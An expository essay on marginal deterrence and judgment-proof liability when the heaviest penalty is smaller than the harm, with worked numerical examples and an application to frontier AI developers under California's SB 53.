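# Marginal deterrence when the heaviest penalty is smaller than the harm

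## What marginal deterrence is and where the idea came from

Marginal deterrence is the discouragement of a worse offence relative to a lesser one, created by the difference between their sanctions. A robber who faces ten years for robbery and life for murder has a reason to leave the victim alive. If both crimes carry life, that reason disappears, and the robber may gain by killing a witness. Absolute deterrence is the discouragement of offending at all. A law can frighten most people away from robbery and still do nothing to stop the remaining robbers from killing. The term "marginal deterrence" comes from the economics of law enforcement and dates from 1970, but the idea is about two centuries older.

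### The basic model of deterrence

Economists treat an offence as a choice like any other, in which the offender weighs an expected gain against the risk of punishment. The expected sanction is the penalty multiplied by the probability that a court imposes it, so a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction is an expected sanction of $100. In the simplest version of the model, a person offends when the gain exceeds the expected sanction.

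The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham worked through the same arithmetic in *The Rationale of Punishment*. If a crime brings a profit of £10 and the chance of punishment is one in two, a £10 penalty deters only as much as a certain loss of £5, so the legislator has to raise it to £20 to cancel the profit. Bentham counted as profit every advantage, real or apparent, that moves someone to commit the crime, so the model covers revenge as well as theft.

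The model requires only that people offend less, on the whole, when conviction becomes more likely or the penalty heavier. They don't have to know the exact odds or do any calculations.

### Becker's case for very high penalties

The modern literature starts with the economist Gary Becker, who asked in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) how much enforcement and punishment a society should use. In his account, the best policy minimises the sum of the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them.

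Raising the probability of catching and convicting offenders is expensive because it takes police, judges and juries. Raising the fine costs the state almost nothing. Suppose a city catches half of all offenders and fines each one $1,000. It could instead catch one in a hundred and fine that one $50,000. The expected sanction is $500 either way, so people who care only about the average outcome (economists call them risk-neutral) commit the same number of offences, and the city saves most of its enforcement budget. The same reasoning applies to the new policy, so the city could raise the fine and cut enforcement again. *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), a survey of the field, states that if the fine is below its maximum, society can raise it, lower the probability to match, and save money without losing any deterrence.

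That argument applies equally to every offence, so the fine for littering is the same as the fine for arson, namely the most that the offender can pay. Only the probability of detection can then vary with the seriousness of the offence.

Becker did not recommend this as policy. The available evidence suggested that offenders react more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the penalty. In the model, this means that they like risk, and a rare, enormous penalty deters such people less than a frequent, modest one with the same average. Becker also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very high. The analysis implied that more damaging offences warrant both a higher chance of conviction and a heavier penalty, and American figures for 1960 fitted this. State prisons held murderers for an average of 121 months before first release and people convicted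 of larceny for about 20. Roughly 58 per cent of known murders and 11 per cent of known larcenies led to a conviction, though Becker warned of large errors in these rates.

Still, that conclusion comes from considering the damage from each offence separately. The possibility of an offender switching from one crime to another appears only in a footnote.

### Stigler's objection

The economist George Stigler made offenders' switching between crimes central to his 1970 paper *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, reprinted in a collection as Stigler (1974). He accepted that heavier punishments often cost little and seem always to add deterrence, which raises the question of why society shouldn't punish every crime as heavily as possible. Becker had answered that the offender's gain counts as a benefit to society, which limits how much punishment is worthwhile. Stigler doubted that society places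 any positive value on what a murderer or an arsonist gains from the crime. He argued instead that offenders' choices between crimes set the limit.

If the law punishes both minor assault and murder with death, an attacker has no added legal reason to stop short of murder. A thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take five thousand. Stigler summarized the point: "Marginal costs are necessary to marginal deterrence."

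The algebra is short. Let an offence bring a gain Y, with a probability p of conviction and a fine f. In Becker's model its expected utility to the offender is

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where U is the satisfaction that a given amount of money brings. Now hold p and f fixed and let Y grow. Both terms rise, so the offender always prefers the bigger crime. The pull towards larger crimes weakens only if p or f, or both, grow along with Y.

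Stigler therefore required penalties and chances of detection to increase with what he called the enormity of the offence. The exact condition is that making a crime of any size slightly larger must not raise the criminal's expected takings by more than it raises the expected punishment, so that the criminal has no net gain from committing a larger crime.

Under this condition, the state can adjust both the length of the sentence and the chance of catching the offender. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of kidnapping, where the police can protect victims by trying harder to catch kidnappers who kill than those who don't, even if the sentence is the same. Stigler thought that states already pursue larger crimes more persistently. Private owners also guard large properties themselves, which was Stigler's explanation for why public penalties for theft do not rise in proportion to the sum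 stolen.

Wrongful convictions spoil the schedule from the other end. Stigler argued that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it shrinks the difference that committing the crime makes. Suppose a guilty person has a 30 per cent chance of conviction and an innocent person in the same position has a 10 per cent chance. Offending then adds only 20 percentage points to the risk, and a $1,000 fine deters like a certain loss of $200, where without the mistakes it would deter like a loss of $300. (Stigler called this a loss of marginal deterrence. Since the step runs from no offence to an offence, it is a loss of absolute deterrence in the sense defined above. The logic is the same: what counts is the gap between one option and the next.)

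Stigler also looked at the penalties in American statutes for violating economic regulations and found little sign that they followed a schedule. The maximum fine for giving illegal freight rebates could be ten times as high for a barge operator as for a trucker.

### Eighteenth-century forerunners

Stigler named an argument that critics of the old criminal codes had already made. Eighteenth-century France executed highway robbers whether or not they had killed. Montesquieu objected in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that public safety required some difference in punishment between the two crimes. The Dictionnaire Montesquieu's *Penal law, criminal law* places this passage alongside a royal declaration of 1724 that also made domestic theft a capital crime.

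Montesquieu thought these effects could be seen in other countries. He wrote that in China robbers were cut to pieces only if they had also murdered, and that robbers there did not murder. In Russia, he wrote, the punishment was the same for both crimes, and robbers always killed. He gave no figures, and the contrast is too neat to be strong evidence. His remark about England is more interesting because it concerns the chance of mercy. He believed robbers there spared their victims because robbers could hope for transportation to the colonies and murderers could not. A robber's expected punishment was therefore lighter than a murderer's, even when both received the same sentence.

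Beccaria wrote in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that if two crimes harm society unequally but carry the same punishment, nothing deters people from committing the greater one whenever it brings them more advantage. He imagined a scale of crimes with a matching scale of punishments. The crimes ranged from acts that tend directly to dissolve society down to the smallest injustice to one of its members.

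Bentham made the rule more like an instruction for drafting laws. He called two offences "in competition" when a person has the power to commit both. Thieves inside a house, for example, can steal, or they can also injure, kill or burn. The penalty for the greater offence must then be high enough to make them prefer the lesser. Bentham saw that if theft and murder carry equal penalties, thieves have a motive to kill, because murder makes the theft easier and improves their chance of escape.

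Bentham also wanted each part of the harm to add to the punishment. If a thief receives the same punishment for stealing ten shillings as for stealing five, the punishment does not deter him from taking the second five. A legislator who punishes small offences very heavily has no heavier punishment left for large ones.

### One example with numbers

A factory can release a small or large amount of a pollutant into a river. The small release saves the firm $40,000 and does $100,000 of harm. The large one saves $90,000 and does $1 million of harm. Inspectors have a one-half chance of detecting either release. The table gives the firm's saving minus its expected fine under four penalty schedules.

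| Fine for small release | Fine for large release | Net result, small | Net result, large | The firm's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | $120,000 | −$20,000 | +$30,000 | Large release |
| $60,000 | $240,000 | +$10,000 | −$30,000 | Small release |
| $100,000 | $240,000 | −$10,000 | −$30,000 | No release |
| $10,000 | $120,000 | +$35,000 | +$30,000 | Small release |

The flat schedule in the top row makes the small release unprofitable. But the large release saves the firm another $50,000 and adds nothing to the expected fine, so the firm does the larger harm. Marginal deterrence requires the gap between the two expected fines to exceed that $50,000. In the second row the gap is $90,000, and the firm limits itself to the small release. The third row achieves absolute deterrence because each expected fine is larger than the saving from that release, so the firm releases nothing.

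Now suppose that the firm could never pay more than $120,000, which rules out the second and third rows. The state can still steer the firm away from the large release, but only by cutting the fine for the small one below $20,000, as in the bottom row, and with a fine that low the firm will certainly commit the small one. Polinsky and Shavell make the general point that the state may have to set the lower penalties too low to prevent the lesser offence in order to make the schedule steep enough. Marginal deterrence is therefore a second-best aim. It matters because some people will offend whatever the penalties are, and it is better that they do less harm.

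### Harms that outgrow every penalty

Under Stigler's rule, the legislator keeps adding punishment as offences get worse, but eventually there is none left to add. A company can pay only until it is insolvent, and a prisoner can serve only until death. The ceiling is the heaviest sanction that anyone can impose on an offender. The expected sanction cannot exceed the ceiling either, because the probability of punishment cannot exceed one. Bentham had already listed among his errors of punishment a penalty with a fixed limit that the gain from the crime may exceed.

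For most offences this hardly matters, because the harm is small enough that a heavier penalty is still available. It matters a great deal for catastrophic harm, which means harm on the scale of mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage, up to the collapse of civilization. Under California's SB 53 (2025), a law on advanced AI, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The definition has no upper limit, so an accident that seriously injures 51 people is in the same category as one that kills most of humanity.

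The law applies to frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its test is whether training a model took more than 10^26 computing operations, but that threshold is already only a rough guide. Anthropic's chief science officer reported in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less. It is therefore safer to think of a frontier developer as a company at the leading edge.

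California's legislators were concerned about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems. They wrote that public safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which is close to what Beccaria wanted from a scale of punishments. The same law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, for failures such as not reporting an incident or not following a published safety plan. A developer could lose more than that because its duties under other laws remain in force, but there is also a limit to what those laws can impose.

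In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a study of public models for the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that AI models' research abilities are improving fast and getting harder to measure. Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. Kaplan said one reason to keep that process under human oversight is uncertainty about alignment, meaning whether such systems will reliably do what their makers intend.

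A frontier developer may have to choose between a plan that risks a serious but bounded accident and a more profitable plan that risks a disaster thousands of times larger. If the smaller accident would already bankrupt the company and send its managers to prison for life, there is no heavier legal penalty left for the larger one. The question is what, if anything, can still make them choose the less dangerous plan.

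## How to set penalties when the highest one is fixed

An offender choosing between two crimes compares what each would leave after punishment. Call the lesser crime offence 1, with a gain G1 and a penalty F1, and the greater crime offence 2, with a gain G2 and a penalty F2. Suppose for now that the authorities convict both kinds of offender with the same probability p. The offender then expects G1 − pF1 from the first crime and G2 − pF2 from the second, and has no reason to prefer the worse one as long as

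G1 − pF1 ≥ G2 − pF2,

which rearranges to

p(F2 − F1) ≥ G2 − G1.

This is Stigler's condition applied to two separate crimes. The extra expected punishment, on the left, must at least equal the extra gain, on the right. If the two are equal, the offender is indifferent, so in practice the extra expected punishment should be slightly larger.

Harm does not appear in this condition. Suppose a chemical firm can save $2 million by choosing a process that might kill ten thousand people instead of one that might kill ten. If the chance of conviction is one-half, the two fines must differ by at least $4 million. That minimum would be the same if the worse process might kill ten million people. The gain here, as in Bentham, includes everything that motivates the offender. A manager horrified by the thought of ten million deaths therefore gains less from the worse process, and a smaller difference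 between the fines is enough.

Economists usually start from a different rule, which ties the penalty to the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, observe that marginal deterrence follows automatically when the expected sanction equals the harm at every level. If each gallon of waste does $100 of damage to a lake, a polluter who dumps five gallons instead of one should expect to pay $500 instead of $100. The polluter then dumps the extra gallons only if dumping them is worth more than the damage. The state needs to know only the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, count this as an advantage of strict liability, under which a person pays for harm whether or not they were at fault.

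A ceiling below the harm rules out that method. The legislator can still satisfy the incentive condition, but now has to estimate what offenders stand to gain, which offenders know much better. If the estimate is too low, the gap between penalties will be too small.

Marginal deterrence is still possible with a ceiling below the harm. It fails if the schedule is flat at the top, because F2 − F1 is then zero and any extra gain favours the worse crime. It also fails if the extra gain exceeds p times the ceiling, because even the widest possible gap, with F1 at zero and F2 at the ceiling, is then too narrow.

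If the maximum fine is $100 million and the chance of conviction is one-half, the expected fine cannot exceed $50 million. Suppose offence 1 is worth $20 million to a firm. If offence 2 is worth $45 million, the maximum fine makes it unprofitable, and a heavy enough fine for offence 1 keeps the firm from offending at all. If offence 2 is worth $60 million, no fine can make it unprofitable, but the state can make it less profitable than offence 1 by setting the fine for offence 1 below $20 million. If offence 2 is worth $75 million, the firm gains $55 million more from it than from offence 1, which exceeds the highest expected fine, so the firm would commit offence 2 even if offence 1 were legal.

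### The cost of lowering the lesser penalty

If p stays the same, the only way to widen the gap once F2 has reached the ceiling is to lower F1. That lowers the expected penalty for offence 1 for everyone, including people who would otherwise have obeyed the law.

In this example, a hundred waste hauliers can dump their loads on open land or in a reservoir. Dumping on land does $50,000 of harm and dumping in the reservoir does $1 million. The highest possible fine is $100,000, and inspectors catch half of all dumpers. Ninety of the hauliers are small firms that would save $25,000 by dumping on land and $35,000 by using the reservoir. The other ten are large firms that would save $40,000 on land and $70,000 in the reservoir.

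| Fine for dumping on land | Fine for using the reservoir | 90 small firms | 10 large firms | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | Obey the law | Use the reservoir | $10 million |
| $36,000 | $100,000 | Dump on land | Dump on land | $5 million |

Under equal fines, each large firm expects to pay $50,000 wherever it dumps, so it chooses the reservoir and comes out $20,000 ahead. The lower fine for land makes dumping there worth $22,000 to the firm, so it switches. But the small firms, which the $100,000 fine had deterred, now gain $7,000 each by dumping on land. The fine for land cannot achieve both aims, because the large firms switch only if it is below $40,000 and the small firms obey the law only if it is at least $50,000.

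Counting harm alone, the trade is worth making when

(number who switch down) × (H2 − H1) > (number who start offending) × H1,

where H1 and H2 are the harms of the two offences. In the example, ten firms each do $950,000 less harm, a saving of $9.5 million, and ninety firms each do $50,000 of new harm, a cost of $4.5 million. If the reservoir offence did only $400,000 of harm, the saving would shrink to $3.5 million and the state should keep the fines equal. The break-even point is $500,000. (Economists who credit offenders' gains to society would adjust both sides of the inequality.)

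If the worse offence does a thousand times as much harm as the lesser one, a single firm that switches from the worse to the lesser offsets the harm from nearly a thousand firms that start committing the lesser one. This is a strong argument for treating lesser offences leniently when the greater one is a catastrophe, but it holds only if the lower fine leads some firms to switch. If the large firms stood to gain an extra $60,000 from the reservoir, they would keep using it even if the fine for land were cut to nothing, and the cut would add ninety new offenders.

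The cut can also be made without creating new offenders. If the small firms would save only $15,000 by dumping on land, a $36,000 fine would still stop them, because they would expect to pay $18,000. Lowering F1 creates new offenders only when some people's gain from offence 1 lies between the new expected sanction and the old one. The legislator therefore needs to know about the people who currently obey the law as well as those who don't.

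In practice, a legislature would also find it hard to defend a token penalty for an accident that kills hundreds, even if it is a lesser offence than a disaster that kills millions.

### Detecting the worse offence more often

The state can also widen the gap through detection. If the two offences carry different probabilities of conviction, p1 and p2, the condition becomes

p2F2 − p1F1 ≥ G2 − G1.

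Suppose the state keeps both fines at the $100,000 ceiling but posts guards at the reservoir, which raises the chance of catching someone there from 50 to just over 70 per cent. The large firms would then expect to lose money by dumping in the reservoir as well as on land, so all hundred hauliers would obey the law. The state would have to pay for the guards, but it would achieve this improvement without causing ninety new offences.

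Whether the state can do this depends on how it detects offences. Steven Shavell's *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law* distinguishes specific enforcement, which is aimed at a single type of offence, from general enforcement, which affects the chance of catching many types. A guard at a reservoir provides specific enforcement, while a police officer on the beat provides general enforcement, as does a tax auditor who may find several kinds of error in the same return.

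*A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (Shavell 1992) later applied the distinction to offenders who choose between crimes. When enforcement is general, so that every act carries the same chance of capture, penalties may need to rise more with harm than they would if each person were considering only one crime. The steeper scale gives people who will offend anyway a reason to choose a less harmful act. When enforcement is specific to each act, the best penalty is the same for every act.

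Equal penalties can preserve marginal deterrence if the state catches a larger share of serious offenders than of minor ones. Suppose it wants an expected sanction of $20,000 for the lesser offence and $50,000 for the greater. It can set fines of $40,000 and $100,000 and catch half of each group. Or it can set both fines at $100,000 and catch half of the serious offenders but only a fifth of the minor ones. Offenders face the same incentives either way, but the second policy needs fewer inspectors. This applies Becker's argument for high fines to the lesser offence.

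Under general enforcement, where the same patrols detect both minor and serious offences, the state cannot save money by raising the fines for minor offences and cutting patrols. Polinsky and Shavell attribute this to the ceiling on fines. For a given chance of detection, the ideal fine is the harm divided by the probability, up to the maximum that the offender can pay. With a one-quarter chance of detection and a $100,000 ceiling, an act that does $5,000 of harm carries a fine of $20,000, and an act that does $25,000 of harm carries the maximum. If the state halved its patrols, it could double the $20,000 fine to compensate, but it could not raise the fines at the ceiling. It therefore has to keep enough patrols to deter serious offences, and at that level minor offences do not need maximum fines.

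This schedule works well for small harms but is flat for large ones. Because the fine rises with harm from the bottom of the scale, it reaches the maximum at minor offences. An act that does $30,000 of harm carries the same $100,000 fine as one that does $30 million.

### Why some minor acts should go unpunished

Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, worked out how to set penalties across a range of acts under general enforcement. In their model the state monitors every act at the same rate, though it can prosecute and punish them at different rates. Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2019), in *Marginal deterrence at work*, summarize the basic version, in which prosecution and punishment cost nothing. People differ in how much they gain from breaking the law, and those with more to gain also gain more from each increase in the severity of the act. The state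 doesn't know how much each person stands to gain, so it has to set the same schedule of penalties for everyone and let each person choose an act.

To get a particular type of offender to commit a milder crime, the state has to raise the penalty for the crime that offender now commits. It must also raise the penalties for all worse crimes, or the offender may switch to one of them. Because the maximum is fixed, the state soon cannot raise them any further. Under the best feasible policy in the model, every type of offender commits a more severe crime than the state would choose for them if it knew what they stood to gain.

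Mookherjee and Png found that for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise less than the harm does. If dumping a second gallon does another $100 of damage, the expected fine should rise by less than $100. Some very minor acts should be legal. For more harmful acts, the expected penalty may rise faster or more slowly than the harm, depending on what the state spends on monitoring compared with prosecution and punishment.

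A small example shows why legalization can help. A factory can break a safety rule in a minor way and gain $20,000, in a moderate way and gain $40,000, or in a severe way and gain $60,000. The highest possible expected sanction is $50,000, so the severe violation leaves a profit of at least $10,000. The factory will therefore prefer the minor violation only if the expected sanction for it is below $10,000, which is too little to deter a violation that gains $20,000. With such a sanction in place, the state would also have to raise the sanction for the moderate violation to keep the factory from moving up to that one. If the minor violation is legal, expected sanctions of just over $20,000 for the moderate violation and $50,000 for the severe one are enough to make the factory settle for the minor one.

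A small fine on the minor violation would still deter other factories with less to gain. For very minor acts, though, the fine prevents little harm, so society loses little by allowing them.

As Crinò and colleagues explain, more expensive detection in this model leads to more legalization and to lower penalties for the remaining crimes that are not already at the maximum. Becker's reasoning suggests raising fines instead, to compensate for the reduced detection. Suppose that a severe crime already carries the maximum fine of $100,000, a moderate one carries $60,000 and the state catches half of all offenders. The expected fines differ by $20,000, so a person who would gain an extra $18,000 from the severe crime chooses the moderate one. If the state can afford to catch only 40 per cent of offenders, the difference shrinks to $16,000 and this person switches to the severe crime. The maximum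 cannot rise, so the state has to cut the fine for the moderate crime below $55,000 to make this person choose it again.

All this depends on offenders gaining different amounts from the same crime. If everyone gained the same amount, the state would need only one step in its penalties. It could legalize every act up to the level it was willing to tolerate and impose the maximum on everything worse.

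### Sending a fixed number of investigators to the worst cases

*Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) studies an enforcement agency that falls between general and specific enforcement, because its staff is fixed in advance but it can choose whom to investigate. A tax office may promise to audit every return with deductions above $100,000, but if an unusual number of people claim that much, it won't have enough auditors. Each offender's chance of being caught therefore falls as more people offend.

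Their model has two potential offenders and an agency that can investigate only one of them. Each person chooses no crime, a moderate crime or a severe one. The agency receives an imperfect signal of what each has done and investigates whoever appears to have done worse. If both have done the same thing, each has a one-half chance of being investigated. Someone who commits a less serious crime than the other person is less likely to be investigated, so their expected penalty is lower even when both crimes carry the same penalty.

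Suppose that two firms face a maximum fine of $100,000, and that each would gain $26,000 from a moderate crime and $52,000 from a severe one. If one firm goes one step further than its rival (moderate crime against none, or severe against moderate), it has a 60 per cent chance of being investigated and the rival has a 40 per cent chance. If it goes two steps further (severe crime against none), the chances are 70 and 30 per cent.

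If both crimes carry the maximum fine, two outcomes are stable. When neither firm offends, neither wants to start, because a lone severe offender would expect to pay $70,000. When both commit the severe crime, which Bond and Hagerty call a crime wave, each expects to pay only $50,000 and comes out $2,000 ahead. Neither firm then wants to cut back to the moderate crime, because reducing its risk of investigation from 50 to 40 per cent would save it $10,000 in expected fines but lose it $26,000 in gains.

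If the fine for the moderate crime is cut to $55,000, a firm that switches to it while its rival stays at the severe crime expects to pay $22,000. That leaves it $4,000, more than the $2,000 it would make by staying at the severe crime, so the firms will no longer both commit the severe crime. They won't both commit the moderate crime either, because each would then have a one-half chance of a $55,000 fine, an expected cost of $27,500 against a gain of $26,000. The only outcome left is that both obey the law, so lowering the penalty for the moderate crime has deterred both crimes.

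The same cut in the moderate crime's fine can backfire. Suppose the firms would instead gain $34,000 from the moderate crime and $68,000 from the severe one, and that both obey the law when both fines are at the maximum. With the moderate fine at $55,000, a firm that commits the moderate crime while its rival obeys the law expects to pay $33,000 and comes out $1,000 ahead. Its rival can then clear $8,000 from the severe crime, more than from the moderate one. Once the rival does so, the first firm is better off switching to the severe crime, so both firms end up committing it.

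Bond and Hagerty proved a general version of this contrast. If the high-crime outcome prevails whenever two outcomes are possible, some reduction in the moderate penalty always lowers crime. If the low-crime outcome prevails, a reduction often raises crime, and always does when the agency's signals are inaccurate enough. A state considering leniency for lesser offences should therefore first check whether the worse ones are already common.

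In a crime wave, the best penalty for the moderate crime falls as the harm from the severe crime grows, and rises with the harm from the moderate crime. This agrees with the hauliers' arithmetic. More accurate signals also raise the moderate penalty towards the maximum, at least when offenders' gains are spread evenly, because they lead investigators more reliably to the worse offender.

When the low-crime outcome prevails and signals are accurate enough, adding investigators can make severe crime more likely, even though it also makes it more likely that nobody offends. With many investigators, someone who commits a moderate crime is already likely to be investigated, so committing a severe one adds less to the risk. Bond and Hagerty conclude that an agency with a larger budget may do better to spend it on information about whom to investigate than on more investigators.

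This mechanism works only if there are at least two potential offenders and the agency has too few staff to investigate them all. Otherwise, the investigator will not move to somebody else when an offender cuts back. The agency also needs some sign of how serious each offence is before it begins a full investigation.

### When the worse crime does not need the heavier penalty

Economic models do not always support heavier penalties for worse crimes. Wilde (1992), in *Criminal choice, nonmonetary sanctions and marginal deterrence*, started from Becker's case for extreme penalties. Becker's argument applies even to prison, which is expensive, because a threat that deters everyone never has to be carried out. But it works only if the maximum penalty is high enough to deter everyone.

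Wilde looked for conditions under which penalties should instead rise from one type of crime to the next. In an earlier version of the paper, Wilde (1989) reported that his most general model does not imply that more harmful acts should receive heavier sanctions. Some special cases do imply this, and he left readers to judge whether those cases were reasonable. The more harmful of two crimes should receive a heavier penalty only if the costs of enforcing the law against them are linked, as when the same patrol looks for both. This fits Shavell's finding that graded penalties depend on general enforcement.

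Under the incentive condition, the worse crime doesn't need a heavier penalty if it brings a smaller gain than the lesser one. G2 − G1 is then negative, and the offender prefers the lesser crime even when both carry the same penalty. Most burglars, for example, gain nothing by setting fire to the house. A legislator may still want a heavier penalty for arson to deter people who have a reason to burn houses, or because arsonists deserve it, but it isn't needed to keep ordinary burglars from setting fires.

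Friedman and Sjostrom (1993), in *Hanged for a Sheep*, went further in questioning the usual advice. The title refers to the proverb that one may as well be hanged for a sheep as for a lamb, from which people usually infer that the penalty for stealing the lamb should come down. They agreed that the possibility of a worse crime will probably lower the best penalty for the lesser one, but found that it can also raise that penalty.

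This could happen, for example, if the lesser crime leads to the greater. Suppose one robbery in fifty ends in a killing the robber did not plan. A heavier sentence for robbery then prevents some killings by preventing the robberies that lead to them. Whether the sentence should go up or down depends on how many killers were robbers who panicked and how many weighed one crime against the other.

Friedman and Sjostrom also distinguished crimes that are alternatives from crimes that are only substitutes. Two crimes are alternatives if a person can commit one or the other but not both, as when a thief has time in one night to rob only a shop or a warehouse. They are only substitutes if a person could commit both, but a higher penalty for one leads some people to do more of the other. Friedman and Sjostrom found no necessary relation between the punishments that crimes should carry when they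 are only substitutes.

Crinò and colleagues also distinguish the statutory penalty from the effective punishment, which reflects the chance of conviction as well. Even if the effective punishment ought to rise with the seriousness of the offence, the statutory penalty has to rise with it only if every offence is equally hard to detect. In Shavell's model of specific enforcement, for example, penalties can be equal because extra detection raises the effective punishment for more serious offences. Crinò and colleagues cite a partial exception from Friehe and Miceli, who showed in 2014 that when offenders make their choices one after another, statutory penalties follow the same pattern as effective ones even if detection varies with the crime.

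A heavier sentence also deters less if the worse crime is less likely to lead to a conviction. Suppose a robber has a one-half chance of a ten-year sentence, so the expected sentence is five years, and murder carries a life sentence, counted here as 40 years. If murderers were convicted as often as robbers, killing the victim would raise the expected sentence to 20 years. But the victim is often the best witness. If killing the victim cuts the chance of conviction to one in five, the expected sentence for murder is eight years, and the gap shrinks from 15 years to three. If the chance falls below one in eight, killing the victim lowers the robber's expected sentence. The life sentence is already the maximum, so to widen the gap the state has to shorten the sentence for robbery or solve more murders.

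## Company liability stops at insolvency

A company that causes harm pays the smaller of the harm and the value of its assets. With $100 million in assets, it pays $50 million for a $50 million accident, but $100 million for either a $1 billion accident or a $1 trillion one. Damages rise dollar for dollar with the harm up to $100 million, and they provide marginal deterrence only in that range, because further harm doesn't increase what the company pays.

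Lawyers call a person or firm in this position judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, used the term for anyone who cannot pay an award in full, including firms that can pay most of it. Even large companies can be judgment-proof if they sell a harmful drug or spill enough oil. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could do billions of dollars of harm, but the utility weighs only the loss of its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that isn't worth the risk, and then spend too little on running it safely.

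### Spending to make an accident less likely

In Shavell's model, a firm can spend an amount x on precautions, which lowers the chance of an accident, p(x). Each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The best level of spending for society minimises

x + p(x)H,

the cost of the precautions plus the expected harm. A firm that must pay for any accident it causes, but has only W to pay with, minimises

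x + p(x)W.

The firm stops spending when one more dollar of precaution would save it less than a dollar in expected damages. If the harm H is ten times the firm's wealth W, that dollar would still prevent almost ten dollars of expected harm.

The table shows this for a firm with $100 million in assets and an accident that would do $1 billion of harm.

| Spending on precautions | Chance of an accident | Total cost to society | Total cost to the firm |
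|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $100 million | $10 million |
| $3 million | 5% | $53 million | $8 million |
| $8 million | 2% | $28 million | $10 million |
| $16 million | 1% | $26 million | $17 million |

It would be best for society if the firm spent $16 million on precautions, but the firm minimizes its own costs by spending $3 million, which leaves the chance of an accident five times as high. With only $20 million in assets, it would spend nothing, because $3 million of precautions would save it just $1 million in expected damages. Shavell proved more generally that firms with very few assets take no care, and that above some level of assets, care rises with assets.

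These results assume strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes the care the law requires owes no damages, which gives it a stronger reason to comply. If the law required the $16 million of precautions in the table, any firm with more than $400 million would comply. Under strict liability, only a firm with more than $800 million would spend that much. A negligence rule therefore reduces the problem, provided that courts know how much care to require. It doesn't help with the firm in the table, which would rather be negligent and risk its $100 million.

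When a firm pays for precautions and damages from the same assets, it effectively gets a discount on safety, because if an accident bankrupts it, the money it spent on precautions would otherwise have gone to victims. This can even lead a nearly solvent firm to spend too much on prevention. But the discount is only as large as the chance of an accident. If that chance is one in a thousand, a dollar of precaution costs the firm 99.9 cents, so the effect hardly matters for rare catastrophes.

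### Spending to make an accident smaller

Shavell held the size of the accident fixed, so precautions could only make it less likely. Many safety measures, such as lifeboats, instead limit the damage without changing the chance of an accident. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, found that liability is much less effective at encouraging these measures, because a firm that expects to be insolvent after an accident spends nothing on them.

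In their example, a firm has assets of 100 and a 10 per cent chance of an accident. If it cuts back on a measure that limits damage, the harm from an accident rises from 120 to 240. The expected harm doubles from 12 to 24, but the firm's expected payment stays at 10 because it would lose all its assets in either case. If it instead cut back on prevention and the chance of an accident rose to 20 per cent, its expected payment would double to 20. A firm that any accident would make insolvent therefore has some financial reason to prevent accidents, but none to limit the damage they cause.

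The problem extends to some firms that could pay for the smaller accident. Suppose that a containment system costs x and reduces the harm to h, and that the chance of an accident is p. With the system, the firm's expected cost is x + ph. Without it, the firm expects to lose pW. It buys the system only if

W ≥ h + x/p.

If a $2 million system would reduce the harm from $1 billion to $150 million and the chance of an accident is 5 per cent, the firm needs assets of at least $190 million before it will buy the system. A firm with $160 million could pay for the smaller accident in full, but it still does better to skip the system and accept a 5 per cent chance of losing everything. That costs it $8 million on average, compared with $9.5 million if it buys the system. The term x/p also grows as accidents become rarer. At a chance of one in a thousand, the firm would need $2.15 billion, more than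 the uncontained accident would cost. The system then isn't worth its price to society either, since it would prevent only $850,000 of expected harm. But if the uncontained accident would do $1 trillion of harm, the system would prevent almost $1 billion of expected harm, and the firm would still need $2.15 billion before it would buy it.

Firms can also substitute between preventing accidents and limiting the harm they cause. A shipping company, for example, can buy radar to prevent collisions and lifeboats to save people afterwards. If it drops the lifeboats, a sinking will bankrupt it, so it has more to lose from each collision and may buy more radar than is best for society. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest show that this can happen even to a company that would have stayed solvent with the right amount of both. A regulator who looked only at the radar would overestimate how careful the company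 is.

A frontier developer can take the same two kinds of precaution. Testing a model before release mostly lowers the chance of an accident, while the ability to shut down every running copy limits the damage. If any serious accident would bankrupt the developer, liability gives it some reason to test, though too little, and no reason to build a shutdown system.

### Insurance in the basic model

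A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy liability insurance. Shavell gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might owe $100,000. If this person bought full coverage, 70 percent of the premium would go toward the $70,000 that they could not have paid anyway.

If the law requires insurance, a firm's precautions depend on whether the insurer can observe and price them. If it can, the firm in the table pays for its own expected harm through the premium, so it spends the full $16 million on precautions. If it can't, the premium is the same whatever the firm does, so the firm spends nothing and the chance of an accident rises from 5 to 10 per cent. A fair premium would then be $100 million, everything the firm has, and it would probably leave the business. Compulsory insurance can therefore reduce harm by driving out dangerous firms, even when it makes the remaining ones less careful.

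A legislature can instead require firms to hold minimum assets. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warned that either requirement may keep out some firms with few assets that ought to be in the business. A chemical plant that could do $2 million of harm, with an expected harm of $100,000, is worth running for anyone willing to pay the $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude those who have less.

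### What happened when Texas made drillers insure

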